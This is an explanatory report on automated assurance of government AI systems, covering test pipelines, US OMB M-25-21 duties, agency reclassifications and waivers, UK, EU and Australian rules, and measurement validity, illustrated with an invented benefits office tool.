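# Automated assurance of government AI systems: what machines can check and what people must judge

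## What an assurance pipeline is and why governments want one

Automated assurance uses software to collect and check evidence that an AI system is fit for the work it does. Governments apply it to the systems they use themselves, such as chatbots that answer questions about tax, models that sort incoming post and tools that summarise patients' records. An *assurance pipeline* is the chain of automated steps that carries out these checks. It tests a system before it goes live and monitors it afterwards. It scores the system's outputs, compares the scores with limits, alerts people when something looks wrong, and stores the evidence where officials and auditors can find it.

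People still decide whether to use the system. The main difficulty is working out which steps before that decision a machine can do reliably, and which seem mechanical but need human judgment.

### Testing, evaluation and assurance

Officials often use "testing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), a framework that testers across the UK government wrote for public bodies, separates them by role. Testing generates evidence, evaluation interprets that evidence in context, and assurance gives confidence that the system is safe, fair and accountable.

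Suppose a tool misses 6 of 100 urgent letters in a trial. That count is a test result. Evaluation means measuring how an AI system behaves and interpreting the result against a stated purpose. Here, that includes noticing that all six letters were handwritten and that experienced clerks miss only two in a hundred. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can inspect, that a system is fit for a stated use. An official who had no part in the trial must be able to read the record, see what the trial left out, and have good reason to accept or refuse the tool. The use must be stated because a summariser that is good enough for sorting post may be unfit for deciding claims.

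Boban also distinguishes testing from evaluation by scope. Testing covers the whole system (servers, interfaces, data flows), and evaluation covers the AI model inside it. This does not match the division by role, because checking a model also produces evidence. The division by role is more useful because it applies to any component.

### An invented benefits office

In this invented example, a benefits office receives 4,000 letters a day from claimants and buys a tool that runs on a vendor's language model. The tool reads each scanned letter, writes a three-sentence summary and suggests whether the claim is urgent. A caseworker sees both and decides what to do. One three-page letter is mostly about a change of address but mentions near the end that the landlord will evict the writer on Friday.

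Two real British systems are similar, though neither writes summaries. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that processes about 2 million messages a month from claimants' online accounts and flags those that suggest a risk of harm. The department's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes a tool that reads about 25,000 letters a day and lists people who may need urgent help, for instance because of domestic violence or a risk of suicide. In both cases, staff decide what happens next.

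### The steps of a pipeline

For the invented office, the pipeline would run as follows.

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Law, policy and the office's purpose | A statement someone can check, such as "the tool flags letters that report a coming eviction" |
| Test cases | The requirement, past letters and caseworkers' verdicts on them | Letters paired with the output the office expects |
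| Run | The test letters and one fixed version of the tool | The tool's summaries and urgency suggestions |
| Score | Actual and expected outputs | A number for each quality, such as the share of urgent letters flagged |
| Threshold | The score and a limit that officials chose | Pass, fail or referral to a person |
| Stored evidence | All of the above, with dates and version numbers | A record that an auditor can retrace |
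| Alert | Failed tests and unusual results from live use | A message to a named member of staff |
| Human decision | The record, the alert and the official's knowledge of the setting | Launch, repair, restriction or withdrawal |

People write the requirement, and any gap in it affects every later step. Sometimes there is no requirement. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that vendors had in some instances brought AI capabilities to agencies that had stated no specific need for them. Such an agency has nothing to test against until someone works out what the tool is for. Boban puts target-setting, such as choosing a maximum error rate, in the planning phase. This order matters because a team that sees its score first can choose a limit that the score already meets.

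The middle of the pipeline is a *test harness*, fairly ordinary software that feeds test cases to a system, records the outputs and scores them. The Government Digital Service, which builds the UK government's shared online services, maintains one called *govuk-chat-evaluation* for GOV.UK Chat, its chatbot for questions about official guidance. According to the harness's documentation, a typical task takes a dataset of user inputs and expected outputs, generates the chatbot's actual outputs and compares the two. Each task tests one component, so a bad score indicates which one is at fault.

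For the eviction letter, the urgency suggestion is easy to score because it either matches the caseworkers' verdict or does not. The summary is harder to score because two competent people would word it differently, so an exact comparison with a reference text would fail nearly every good summary. Developers therefore often use a *model grader*, a second language model that scores the first one's output. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes this method for judging answer quality.

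The same account describes using automated and human checks together. Automated evaluation tests each change to the chatbot against fixed measures. Content designers and subject experts read conversation logs, and red teams deliberately try to make the chatbot fail. Live monitoring then flags possible safety and quality problems for human review.

The developers of the letter-scanning tool at the Department for Work and Pensions started with much less. They had at least 15 synthetic documents for each theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters. The model handled the test set without failure. Staff then reviewed its outputs by hand every day in a controlled live setting and adjusted the thresholds. The department probably learned more from those daily reviews than from the test set, because two real letters can hardly represent a daily intake of 25,000.

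An official or a board makes the final decision. In Boban's framework, the testers recommend going ahead, going ahead with conditions, or reworking the system, and a governance body decides and records its approval. When serious problems remain that the team cannot fix, that body must accept them explicitly. *Risk acceptance* is a named official's signed decision to use a system despite its known remaining risks.

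### Why people cannot check everything by hand

The number of government AI systems is rising, although estimates of the increase vary by source. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the US federal total for 2025 as 3,611 uses. Of these, 445 are "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must apply minimum safeguards to these high-impact uses.

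The outlet reports growth of 105% over the 1,757 uses counted for 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts growth at 69%, and the total at five times that of 2023. The lower rate is better because it uses a fuller count for 2024. The *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* from OMB, the White House budget office, eventually listed 2,133 uses.

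Even 69% overstates the change, because NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA said it had changed its reporting, with no major change in actual use. Without NASA in either year, growth was about 51%. The inventory also includes planned and retired systems. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses that agencies have deployed or piloted. But the figures omit the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

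Britain has no comparable total. Murray (2026), a minister, said in the written parliamentary answer *Government Departments* that departments were deploying a growing number of tools but that no single mandatory mechanism counts them all. Departments must publish standard descriptions of certain algorithmic tools, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 published records.

Record-keeping has not kept pace with this growth. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the US inventory lacked some required information about how agencies were reducing the risks. It is a failure of assurance that outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards are missing or just weren't recorded.

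A single system can also produce more answers than staff can check. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in the web pilot, and that staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, or about 4.5%. In May 2026 the chatbot opened to the GOV.UK app's 563,000 registered users, though they have to opt in, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

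If checking one paper letter took two minutes, checking 25,000 a day would take 833 hours, or the work of about 110 full-time staff. With that many people, the department could sort the post without automation. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Agriculture Department official who says his agency no longer has the resources for a human in the loop.

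Sampling helps when there are too many answers to check. Reviewers can learn a good deal about average quality from a thousand well-chosen answers, even if they miss most individual mistakes. But a sample describes only the version of the system that produced it, and that version will eventually be replaced.

Microsoft's policy for its US government cloud is to retire a model version 18 months after commercial launch and to make the replacement available for testing about 30 days before retirement. For some kinds of deployment, the company then upgrades the model automatically. Some models stay available longer. Microsoft's retirement schedule lists October 2026 for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 as its successor. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and advises customers to test newer ones well before the deadline.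 A month-long manual review at the benefits office could use up an entire 30-day overlap between the old model and the new one.

Changes smaller than a new model can also matter. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate*, part of an Australian government standard, warns that a step change in test data or parameters can have significant effects on an AI system. It calls for more robust regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests to see whether a change has broken anything. Automation has its clearest advantage here, because once the office has built its set of test letters, running them again takes little more than computing time, while a second manual review takes as much work as the first.

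Open-ended outputs are especially hard to review by hand. An urgency flag has only two possible values, but a summary of the same letter can be good or bad in countless ways, and the worst errors are often omissions. The Government Digital Service reports that when GOV.UK Chat gives an inaccurate answer, it has often answered some parts of the question and left out others. To notice what is missing, a reviewer has to know the source material, which takes far longer than judging whether the answer reads well. Open-endedness also makes automated scores less trustworthy, so Boban recommends human evaluation alongside numerical measures for generative systems.

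### Three kinds of question

The questions an official might ask about the benefits office tool differ in what it would take to answer them.

Some questions concern facts that a machine can observe, such as whether the tool returned a summary within five seconds, which model version wrote it, and whether the system kept a copy. Software can answer these for every letter, and if two programs disagree, one of them has a bug.

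A machine can estimate other properties only by comparison with *human labels*, which are people's verdicts on test cases or outputs. Examples are whether a summary is faithful to the letter and whether the letter is urgent. The estimate is only as good as the labels. For its message-flagging model, the Department for Work and Pensions reports a precision of 15.3% in 2024 (about 15 of every 100 flagged messages were urgent) and a recall of 79.7% (the model caught about 80 of every 100 urgent messages). However, the staff who labelled the development data had flagged only messages with particular key words, and the department acknowledges that urgent messages without those words may appear in the data as non-urgent. If the 2024 figures rest on similar labels, the true recall could be lower, and rerunning the test with the same labels would not reveal it.

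Finally, someone has to decide what is acceptable. Suppose that one message in a hundred is urgent (the department does not give the real rate), which would mean 20,000 urgent messages among the two million received each month. At the reported precision and recall, the model would catch about 16,000 of them, miss about 4,000 and raise about 88,000 false alarms. A lower threshold would catch more urgent messages but raise more false alarms. Case managers still review the unflagged messages, so a missed message is delayed rather than ignored, but people have to decide how much delay is tolerable and for how many, because the data cannot determine that. According to the department's own record, staff can retrain the model if accuracy or precision become "unacceptable", but the record does not include a figure for what counts as unacceptable.

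Fairness raises the same issue. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, treats designing a discrimination test as a technical matter and defining problematic discrimination as a normative one that depends on the law and norms of the field. Boban likewise expects people to sign off on any disparity that remains after testing and to give their reasons.

All three kinds of question came up in the release of GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service measured an average response time of 10.7 seconds, which requires only a timer. It estimated accuracy at 90%, using subject experts and automated tools. It then judged the chatbot ready for the app's users, though another government could have decided to wait based on the same two numbers.

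This is a working division, and many requirements involve both facts and judgment. Once officials set a limit of 95%, whether a score meets it is an observable fact, and people can forget that someone chose the number. Labels also depend on choices. Before any caseworker marks the eviction letter as urgent, someone has to decide that a coming eviction counts as urgent and, perhaps, that a late payment does not. A machine can also confirm that an impact assessment is on file without establishing whether it is any good. If most legal and ethical requirements mix facts and judgment in this way, officials will have to break each one into parts before they can say which parts to automate.

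## What government programmes require, duty by duty

Most of the requirements that US federal agencies have to break down are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they followed all seven, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

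M-25-21 excludes national security systems and exempts the intelligence agencies from the seven practices. A pilot of limited scale and duration is also exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The Defense Department has its own programme, Responsible AI. GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, counts 378 AI uses there. It recommends clarifying the roles of the forum that handles the programme's problems and acting on the programme's workforce needs.

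### The seven practices

Testing before launch is the duty best suited to software. A test harness can run the cases, score the outputs and file the results. But OMB also wants the testing to reflect expected real-world outcomes and requires a plan for reducing risks, so people have to say what those outcomes and risks are. OMB's memo, M-25-21, contains no metric, sample size or pass mark. At the invented benefits office, the outcome that matters is a caseworker reaching the tenant before Friday's eviction. A score for the urgency flag measures only part of that, because the flag doesn't help the tenant if it goes into a queue that staff don't open until Monday.

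The agency completes the AI impact assessment before launch and updates it afterwards. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the schedule for reassessment, and costs. Software can assemble much of this from test scores, dataset summaries and invoices, and can keep the assessment open until every field is filled. It cannot determine whether the expected benefit justifies the possible harm.

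OMB explicitly gives two parts of the assessment to people. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development must look for concerns and gaps, and an individual must sign to accept the risk. The signer must receive the reviewer's comments, but M-25-21 gives the reviewer no veto. OMB wants risk to be accepted at the lowest appropriate level and encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the work's results. Such an official knows the work but has a stake in getting the tool running. The reviewer is the main check on that interest, which is a good reason not to delegate the review to a language model that the development team configured.

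Once a system is live, OMB asks for testing and periodic human review, where feasible, to catch performance or security problems and possible breaches of privacy or civil rights law. OMB lets the agency decide how often people review the system. Software can rerun the test letters every night, log the model version and raise an alert when scores fall. A person has to decide whether a change is a "significant modification", which OMB defines as one that alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations or training misleading.

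Operators need training and assessment specific to the system they use. Software can deliver the course, mark a quiz and lock out anyone whose training has lapsed. But operators must also be able to interpret the system's output and act on it, and a quiz is weak evidence that they can. A supervisor would learn more by watching a caseworker handle a summary that omits an eviction.

The oversight duty requires agencies to provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. This is looser than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests, because nobody has to approve each output. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and cannot practicably wait for human approval. The fail-safe can therefore be fully automatic, though someone has to choose what triggers it and answer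 for the consequences.

Of these duties, appeals can be automated least. People affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An agency may extend an existing appeals process. Software can send the notice, route the case and count the days, but a person has to do the review.

Agencies must also let users and the public comment on the system, where appropriate, and consider the comments when making decisions about it. A language model can sort ten thousand comments by theme in minutes. Officials still need to read some of the comments on rare themes, because a serious fault may produce only one complaint.

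Four of the seven practices contain qualifiers such as "where feasible" and "when appropriate", which make compliance hard to check by machine. A program can detect that a field contains "not applicable" but cannot tell whether that answer is right. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security answered "not applicable" about appeals for Answer Engine, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or losing the freedom to travel.

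### Testing a model the agency cannot open

Officials told GAO that they acquire AI as a service, with the vendor supplying capabilities and outputs on an ongoing basis. An agency that buys AI this way may never see the model's code or training data. In M-25-21, OMB still requires an agency without that access to test the AI by other methods, such as querying the service and observing its outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results.

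When an agency queries a system, it scores the results itself. The benefits office would send test letters through the interface its caseworkers use, collect the summaries and urgency suggestions, and compare them with the caseworkers' verdicts. It would learn how the tool handles those letters but very little about why. It should also record the date and model version, or it may not know later which system it tested.

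If the office gives the vendor its evaluation data, the vendor controls the evaluation. The vendor might test a different configuration from the one it delivers, or report an average that hides a cluster of failures. It could also train its system on the test data, and a system trained this way can score well and still fail in use. OMB separately encourages agencies to make sure that vendors do not do this.

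An agency can follow both pieces of advice if it withholds some test cases from the vendor. The benefits office could give the vendor 300 synthetic letters, which would protect claimants' privacy, and ask for every output rather than a summary score. It could then query the service itself with 200 letters the vendor had not seen. If the two results differed widely, the office would need to find out why. Querying the service would expose these letters to the vendor too, so the contract should forbid the vendor to train on them.

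New purchasing rules help agencies a little. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many federal contracts, issued a standard AI clause around the start of October 2026 and made it mandatory for new contracts from October 19, before formal rulemaking had finished. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), contractors must provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles". The government also reserves the right to evaluate language models for "unsolicited ideological content".

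Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that testing models for bias was hard to criticise but that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Testers will have the same difficulty, because they cannot write a scoring rule for a property that nobody has defined. These two provisions also concern bias. An agency that wants a vendor to run its own letters and return every output would be wise to add that to the contract.

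### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most high-impact uses of any agency in the 2025 inventory, 215 by Global Government Forum's count, although many of these were not in operation. The department filled in nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, which exempted them from the practices.

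That is a fuller record than most agencies produced, but FedScoop established only that the fields were complete.

NASA's inventory entry for its one high-impact use listed monitoring protocols as still in progress and independent review as incomplete, although a spokesperson said the use had proper guardrails. The State Department's entries for its two remaining high-impact uses had no information about an appeals process. A simple script could flag both gaps across all agencies in seconds, but it would also pass all 90 of the Veterans Affairs entries, regardless of the quality of the underlying work.

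The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not posted a public update when FedScoop published its account. Homeland Security, which had been through a partial government shutdown of more than 50 days, posted entries in late July for more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what happened between April and July to the uses that previously had no information about safeguards. M-25-21 required the department to stop any use that did not comply.

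*IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a September report which found that the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

### Moving a system out of the high-impact category

An agency can also avoid the seven practices by deciding that a system is not high-impact. That depends largely on whether the system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action. M-25-21 presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding claims for benefits and screening job applicants. An official can rebut the presumption in writing to the chief AI officer.

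Around the deadline, the Energy Department reclassified Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same for an AI-powered records management system. Its one deployed high-impact use had still not met every requirement. The Energy decision is probably easy to defend, because a general office assistant will rarely be the principal basis for anything that affects someone's rights.

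Some other decisions are harder to defend. In January 2026 Homeland Security rated ELITE, a Palantir tool, as not high-impact because its outputs were "limited to normalized address data", FedScoop reported. Yet an address can determine where officers go. In the July update, Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had already entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved its licence-plate tool back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard fields, although the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. FedScoop also found that one use, Answer Engine, had moved up to high-impact and that information about safeguards had been added to its entry.

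Agencies across the government classified 110 uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not". High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, compared with about 16% for the equivalent categories a year earlier. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would also classify many more systems as high-impact, perhaps including the two office assistants, and each would need the full set of practices. The present definition reduces paperwork but makes classification less consistent. The Small Business Administration, for example, reported no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general called for better classification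 (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has since published the most detailed reading of the definition. Its memorandum of August 27, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), concludes that several hiring uses are generally not high-impact, including tools that screen résumés and summarise candidates. This applies only if an official independently reviews the whole application and justifies the decision from that record. If officials merely approve the AI's output, or restate its reasons without checking them, the use is high-impact.

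Under OPM's reasoning, the classification at the benefits office would depend on what caseworkers do with the letters. A caseworker has an independent basis for a decision after reading all three pages, but not after reading only the summary, which omits the eviction. No test of the model could determine the classification, because the software is the same in both cases.

The office could gather some evidence automatically. Logs would show whether the caseworker opened the letter and for how long, and a text comparison would show whether the recorded reasons repeat the AI's wording. Neither would prove that the caseworker had thought independently, but they could help identify cases where that was very unlikely.

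In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, Alder (2026) reports that OPM's chief information officer said the memorandum was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies. Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but told Alder that a tool can strongly influence a hiring decision and still fall outside the safeguards. Once an agency decides that its officials review files independently, OMB no longer requires it to monitor the tool, though monitoring might have revealed that the officials had stopped reviewing independently. OPM does ask for sampling and quality checks on accuracy, which would help, but independent review takes staff time that some agencies, as Will reported, no longer have.

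### Waivers

OMB allows the chief AI officer to waive one or more of the practices for a system that remains high-impact if compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must decide in writing, based on the particular system and its context, and cannot delegate the decision. The agency then reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publishes a summary and certifies each year that the waiver is still valid. Software can keep the register of waivers and send reminders of these deadlines.

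Agencies have rarely used this power. FedScoop found a waiver in which the Energy Department excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The inventory lists the tool as not high-impact, so M-25-21 would not have required the review anyway.

Homeland Security has since given itself a broader power. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a directive, in effect since September and public since October, that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions. One of these bans improper large-scale surveillance of individuals. Bowman told Wilkinson that the officer could waive it indefinitely, without telling Congress or the public and without an independent check by the department's privacy or civil rights staff.

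The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Read literally, this means a waiver of any of the seven practices must still meet OMB's conditions. The new waiver power therefore matters most for rules found only in the department's own policy, such as the surveillance prohibition, which has no counterpart in M-25-21. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that the consistency requirement will restrain anyone, because a capable officer could put together a justification for almost any waiver. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department already falls short of the minimal transparency standards that apply to it.

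### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Other governments ask for similar checks but assign them differently. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) analysed 37 documents that bear on public bodies' use of AI, 19 from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions. Yorke coded them with AI assistance and checked every entry against the originals, but reports no measure of agreement between coders. The analysis covers the documents' content and does not show how far public bodies comply with them.

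Most of the British documents are guidance. The Government Digital Service's AI Playbook recommends that public bodies take a risk-based approach, find objective measures for judging outputs and make sure people can intervene meaningfully. The cross-government testing framework recommends specific checks, such as whether the handover to a human works and whether non-technical users can spot an invented answer. Departments' transparency records must identify an accountable role, whereas M-25-21 requires an individual's signature. The template for these records lets departments leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models, so a published record may not show which model a department tested.

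The Playbook and the testing framework both date from 2025, and Yorke treated them as current on October 26, 2026. The government's website labels some older documents as the work of an earlier government, which does not withdraw them but is a reason to look for something newer. Yorke's sample includes AI procurement guidelines from 2020 and an assurance roadmap from 2021, because neither was marked as withdrawn, archived or replaced. Officials who rely on either today take a risk, because the technology has changed so much.

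The EU's AI Act is binding law. It divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For high-risk systems, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance and declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. A public deployer must follow those instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For specified uses, it must also register the system and assess its effects on fundamental rights. Yorke points out that a public body that builds a classifier on a purchased model may be both provider and deployer, with the duties of each.

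Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Stand-alone systems include those that assess eligibility for benefits.

The table sets M-25-21 beside the British and EU documents as Yorke describes them.

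| Question | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the measures and pass mark? | The agency | The public body, within its legal duties | The provider, for high-risk systems |
| Who approves the use? | An individual who signs to accept the risk, after internal review | The body itself, sometimes through a senior or ethics board | Usually the deployer; certain police biometric uses need independent authorisation |
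| When must use stop? | When a high-impact use does not comply and has no waiver | Guidance covers pausing and stopping, but binding rules do not | When the deployer has reason to consider that the system presents a specified risk |
| What can the public see? | Inventories, and summaries of waivers and reclassifications | Transparency records | A database of registered systems, with exceptions |

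People affected by a decision also have different ways to challenge it. M-25-21 governs agencies and creates no rights for the public, so a claimant has to rely on the agency's appeals process or on other law. The AI Act lets people complain to authorities and, for certain decisions, gives them a right to an explanation. In Britain, a public body may face legal action under equality law, but the documents seldom specify what happens after a failed check.

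Australia's approach centres on an impact assessment. Its revised policy on government AI, which took effect in December 2025, requires agencies to assess uses that meet set risk criteria. Officials rate the likelihood and severity of various harms, then continue to a fuller assessment unless the risks are low. Software can combine the two ratings into a risk level, but officials supply the ratings, so one who is too optimistic can end the process early.

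The British and EU documents call for testing before use, monitoring, new tests after changes and human review when the stakes are high. Yorke found that they let the organisation choose most measures and thresholds. The organisation also often decides what to report about answers that change from one run to the next, or about difficult cases it left out of the score. These gaps can matter, because in Yorke's experiment setups with nearly equal accuracy labelled about a quarter of the items differently.

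Delegating these choices makes sense to a point, because a central authority could hardly set one pass mark for both summarising letters and reading scans. The testing framework's illustrative threshold is that reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. At the invented benefits office, a tool that barely passed could produce nearly 800 unacceptable summaries from the 4,000 letters received each day. The office would have to decide whether its caseworkers could catch them, and whether a missing eviction date should count the same as a clumsy sentence.

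## Turning a requirement into an automated test

Suppose the benefits office's contract requires the tool's summaries to be accurate. Before software can test this, someone has to define "accurate", choose something observable to stand for it, collect cases, write a scoring rule and set a threshold. Each step involves a human choice, which the software then applies to every letter.

### From "accurate" to three lines of code

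A summary that reports a tenant's change of address but omits their eviction is accurate in one sense, because it contains no false statement. The US standards agency, NIST, splits a similarly broad phrase, "citation quality", into three checks. Testers look at whether the source supports the claim, whether the text captures the source's full message, and whether the source is strong enough for the claim.

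The office could split accuracy in the same way, into faithfulness (the letter supports every statement in the summary) and completeness (the summary includes everything important in the letter). The summary that omits the eviction is faithful but incomplete. Officials would decide what counts as important, and might list deadlines, loss of housing, danger to anyone's health and requests for a call back.

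Software can check whether a summary contains a particular fact, but it cannot directly check whether the summary is complete. Caseworkers would therefore read each test letter and list the facts that its summary must include. For the eviction letter, these are the new address, the eviction and its date. Two caseworkers will sometimes write different lists for the same letter, so the office must decide whether they discuss the difference or a supervisor settles it. A text search can then find the date, but a person or a model grader is needed to recognise that "will lose her flat" means an eviction.

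The choice of test cases can greatly change a score, as the urgency flag shows. If one letter in 100 is urgent, a random sample of 400 would include about four urgent letters, too few to learn much from. The office might instead collect 200 urgent letters and 200 ordinary ones. If the tool flags 180 of the urgent letters and 10 of the ordinary ones, its precision is 95%, because 180 of its 190 flags are correct. But in the daily post of 4,000 letters, only 40 would be urgent. With the same error rates, the tool would raise 36 correct flags and 198 false alarms, a precision of about 15%. An official who sees 95% in a vendor's presentation should therefore ask what mix of letters the test used.

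The scoring rule sets how much each kind of mistake counts, and officials have to choose that weighting. Suppose version A of the tool misses 4% of urgent letters and wrongly flags 20% of ordinary ones, while version B misses 8% and wrongly flags 5%. If the rule averages the two error rates, A scores 12% and B scores 6.5%, so B is better. If the rule counts a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, A scores about 5.5% and B about 7.7%, so A is better.

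For the threshold, the office could start from its experienced caseworkers, who miss two urgent letters in 100. Matching them would be a sensible minimum if the tool's flag decided which letters anyone read that day. A looser limit might do if staff read every letter by the evening anyway. Suppose officials settle on 5%. The test is then short:

```
missed = [x for x in urgent_letters if not flagged(x)]
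if len(missed) / len(urgent_letters) > 0.05:
    block_release()
```

The computer only has to count, divide and compare. Caseworkers decided which letters belong in `urgent_letters`, officials chose the 0.05 threshold, and someone decided that a failure should block the release rather than send a warning.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) also starts with an organisation's own objectives and builds an assessment from them in four stages. According to a commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights, starting there helps because an organisation can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk.

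### Where validity can be lost

*Validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) uses ideas from the social sciences to explain how a test can fail to do this. Some properties, such as socioeconomic status, are *constructs*, which researchers can't observe directly and must infer from something they can, such as income. That inference rests on assumptions that fail for a retired person with a small income and a large house. At the benefits office, urgency is the construct, and the caseworkers' labels are used to measure it.

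Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways to look for a mismatch. One is to check *content validity*, which means asking whether the measure covers the whole construct and whether people agree on what the construct is. The Department for Work and Pensions' key-word labels have weak content validity because a claimant can describe danger without using any of the key words.

The office can also compare its labels with other evidence of urgency, such as emergency payments made within a week of a letter. If many of the letters followed by such payments are labelled "not urgent", the labels are probably wrong. Agreement between different measures of the same construct is called *convergent validity*. *Discriminant validity* means that the score does not track some other property. If the tool flags urgent letters reliably only when they are typed, its urgency score partly measures legibility. *Measuring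 what Matters* (2025), which concerns benchmarks for language models, also recommends measuring only the chosen phenomenon.

*Predictive validity* requires the score to predict outcomes outside the test. A version with a better score should help caseworkers reach more tenants before their evictions, but the office would need to follow cases for weeks to find out whether it does. A NIST outline for a testing standard acknowledges that some characteristics can be tested in theory but not feasibly in practice. The office could follow fifty cases, though following every case would probably be infeasible.

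Jacobs and Wallach also consider the consequences of using a measure. If the office rewards completeness, the vendor can raise the score by cramming every fact into three very long sentences. Caseworkers would start to skim and could miss the eviction in the middle of the second sentence, even though the test records it as present. A length limit would help, but people have to notice the problem before they can add one.

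Automation makes some of these failures more likely. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to know. It recommends treating automated grading as a design decision in its own right and checking the scores against human judgments on a representative sample. At the benefits office, the flag is much easier to score than completeness, so a team short of time might well test only the flag and report that the tool had passed.

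### NIST AI 800-2, stage by stage

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, gives guidance on this kind of testing. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to compare systems or versions. CAISSI, NIST's AI testing centre (then called CAISI), released the guidance as a draft on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or evaluate AI, which would include staff at an agency testing a tool it has bought.

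The first stage is to define the objective and select benchmarks. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that evaluators should record what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether each benchmark measures that property directly or only a proxy for it. NIST considers automated benchmarks most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. By that standard, automated benchmarks are well suited to testing the urgency flag, but poorly suited to testing the quality of a summary or a caseworker's decision after reading it.

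An agency can rarely find a ready-made benchmark for its own work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which is meant to help agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry applications. An agency with laboratories might use it unchanged, but the benefits office will have to write its own test.

In the second stage, evaluators design the protocol, write the code, run the test and fix its bugs. The protocol covers all the procedures, from wording prompts to scoring outputs. NIST wants it to allow fair comparisons between models, reflect real use and control costs. Evaluators may also adjust prompts and settings to show what the model can do. These aims can conflict. A prompt tuned by experts may show the model at its best, but the office needs to know how the tool performs with the vendor's prompt, on scanned letters,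 through the screen that caseworkers use.

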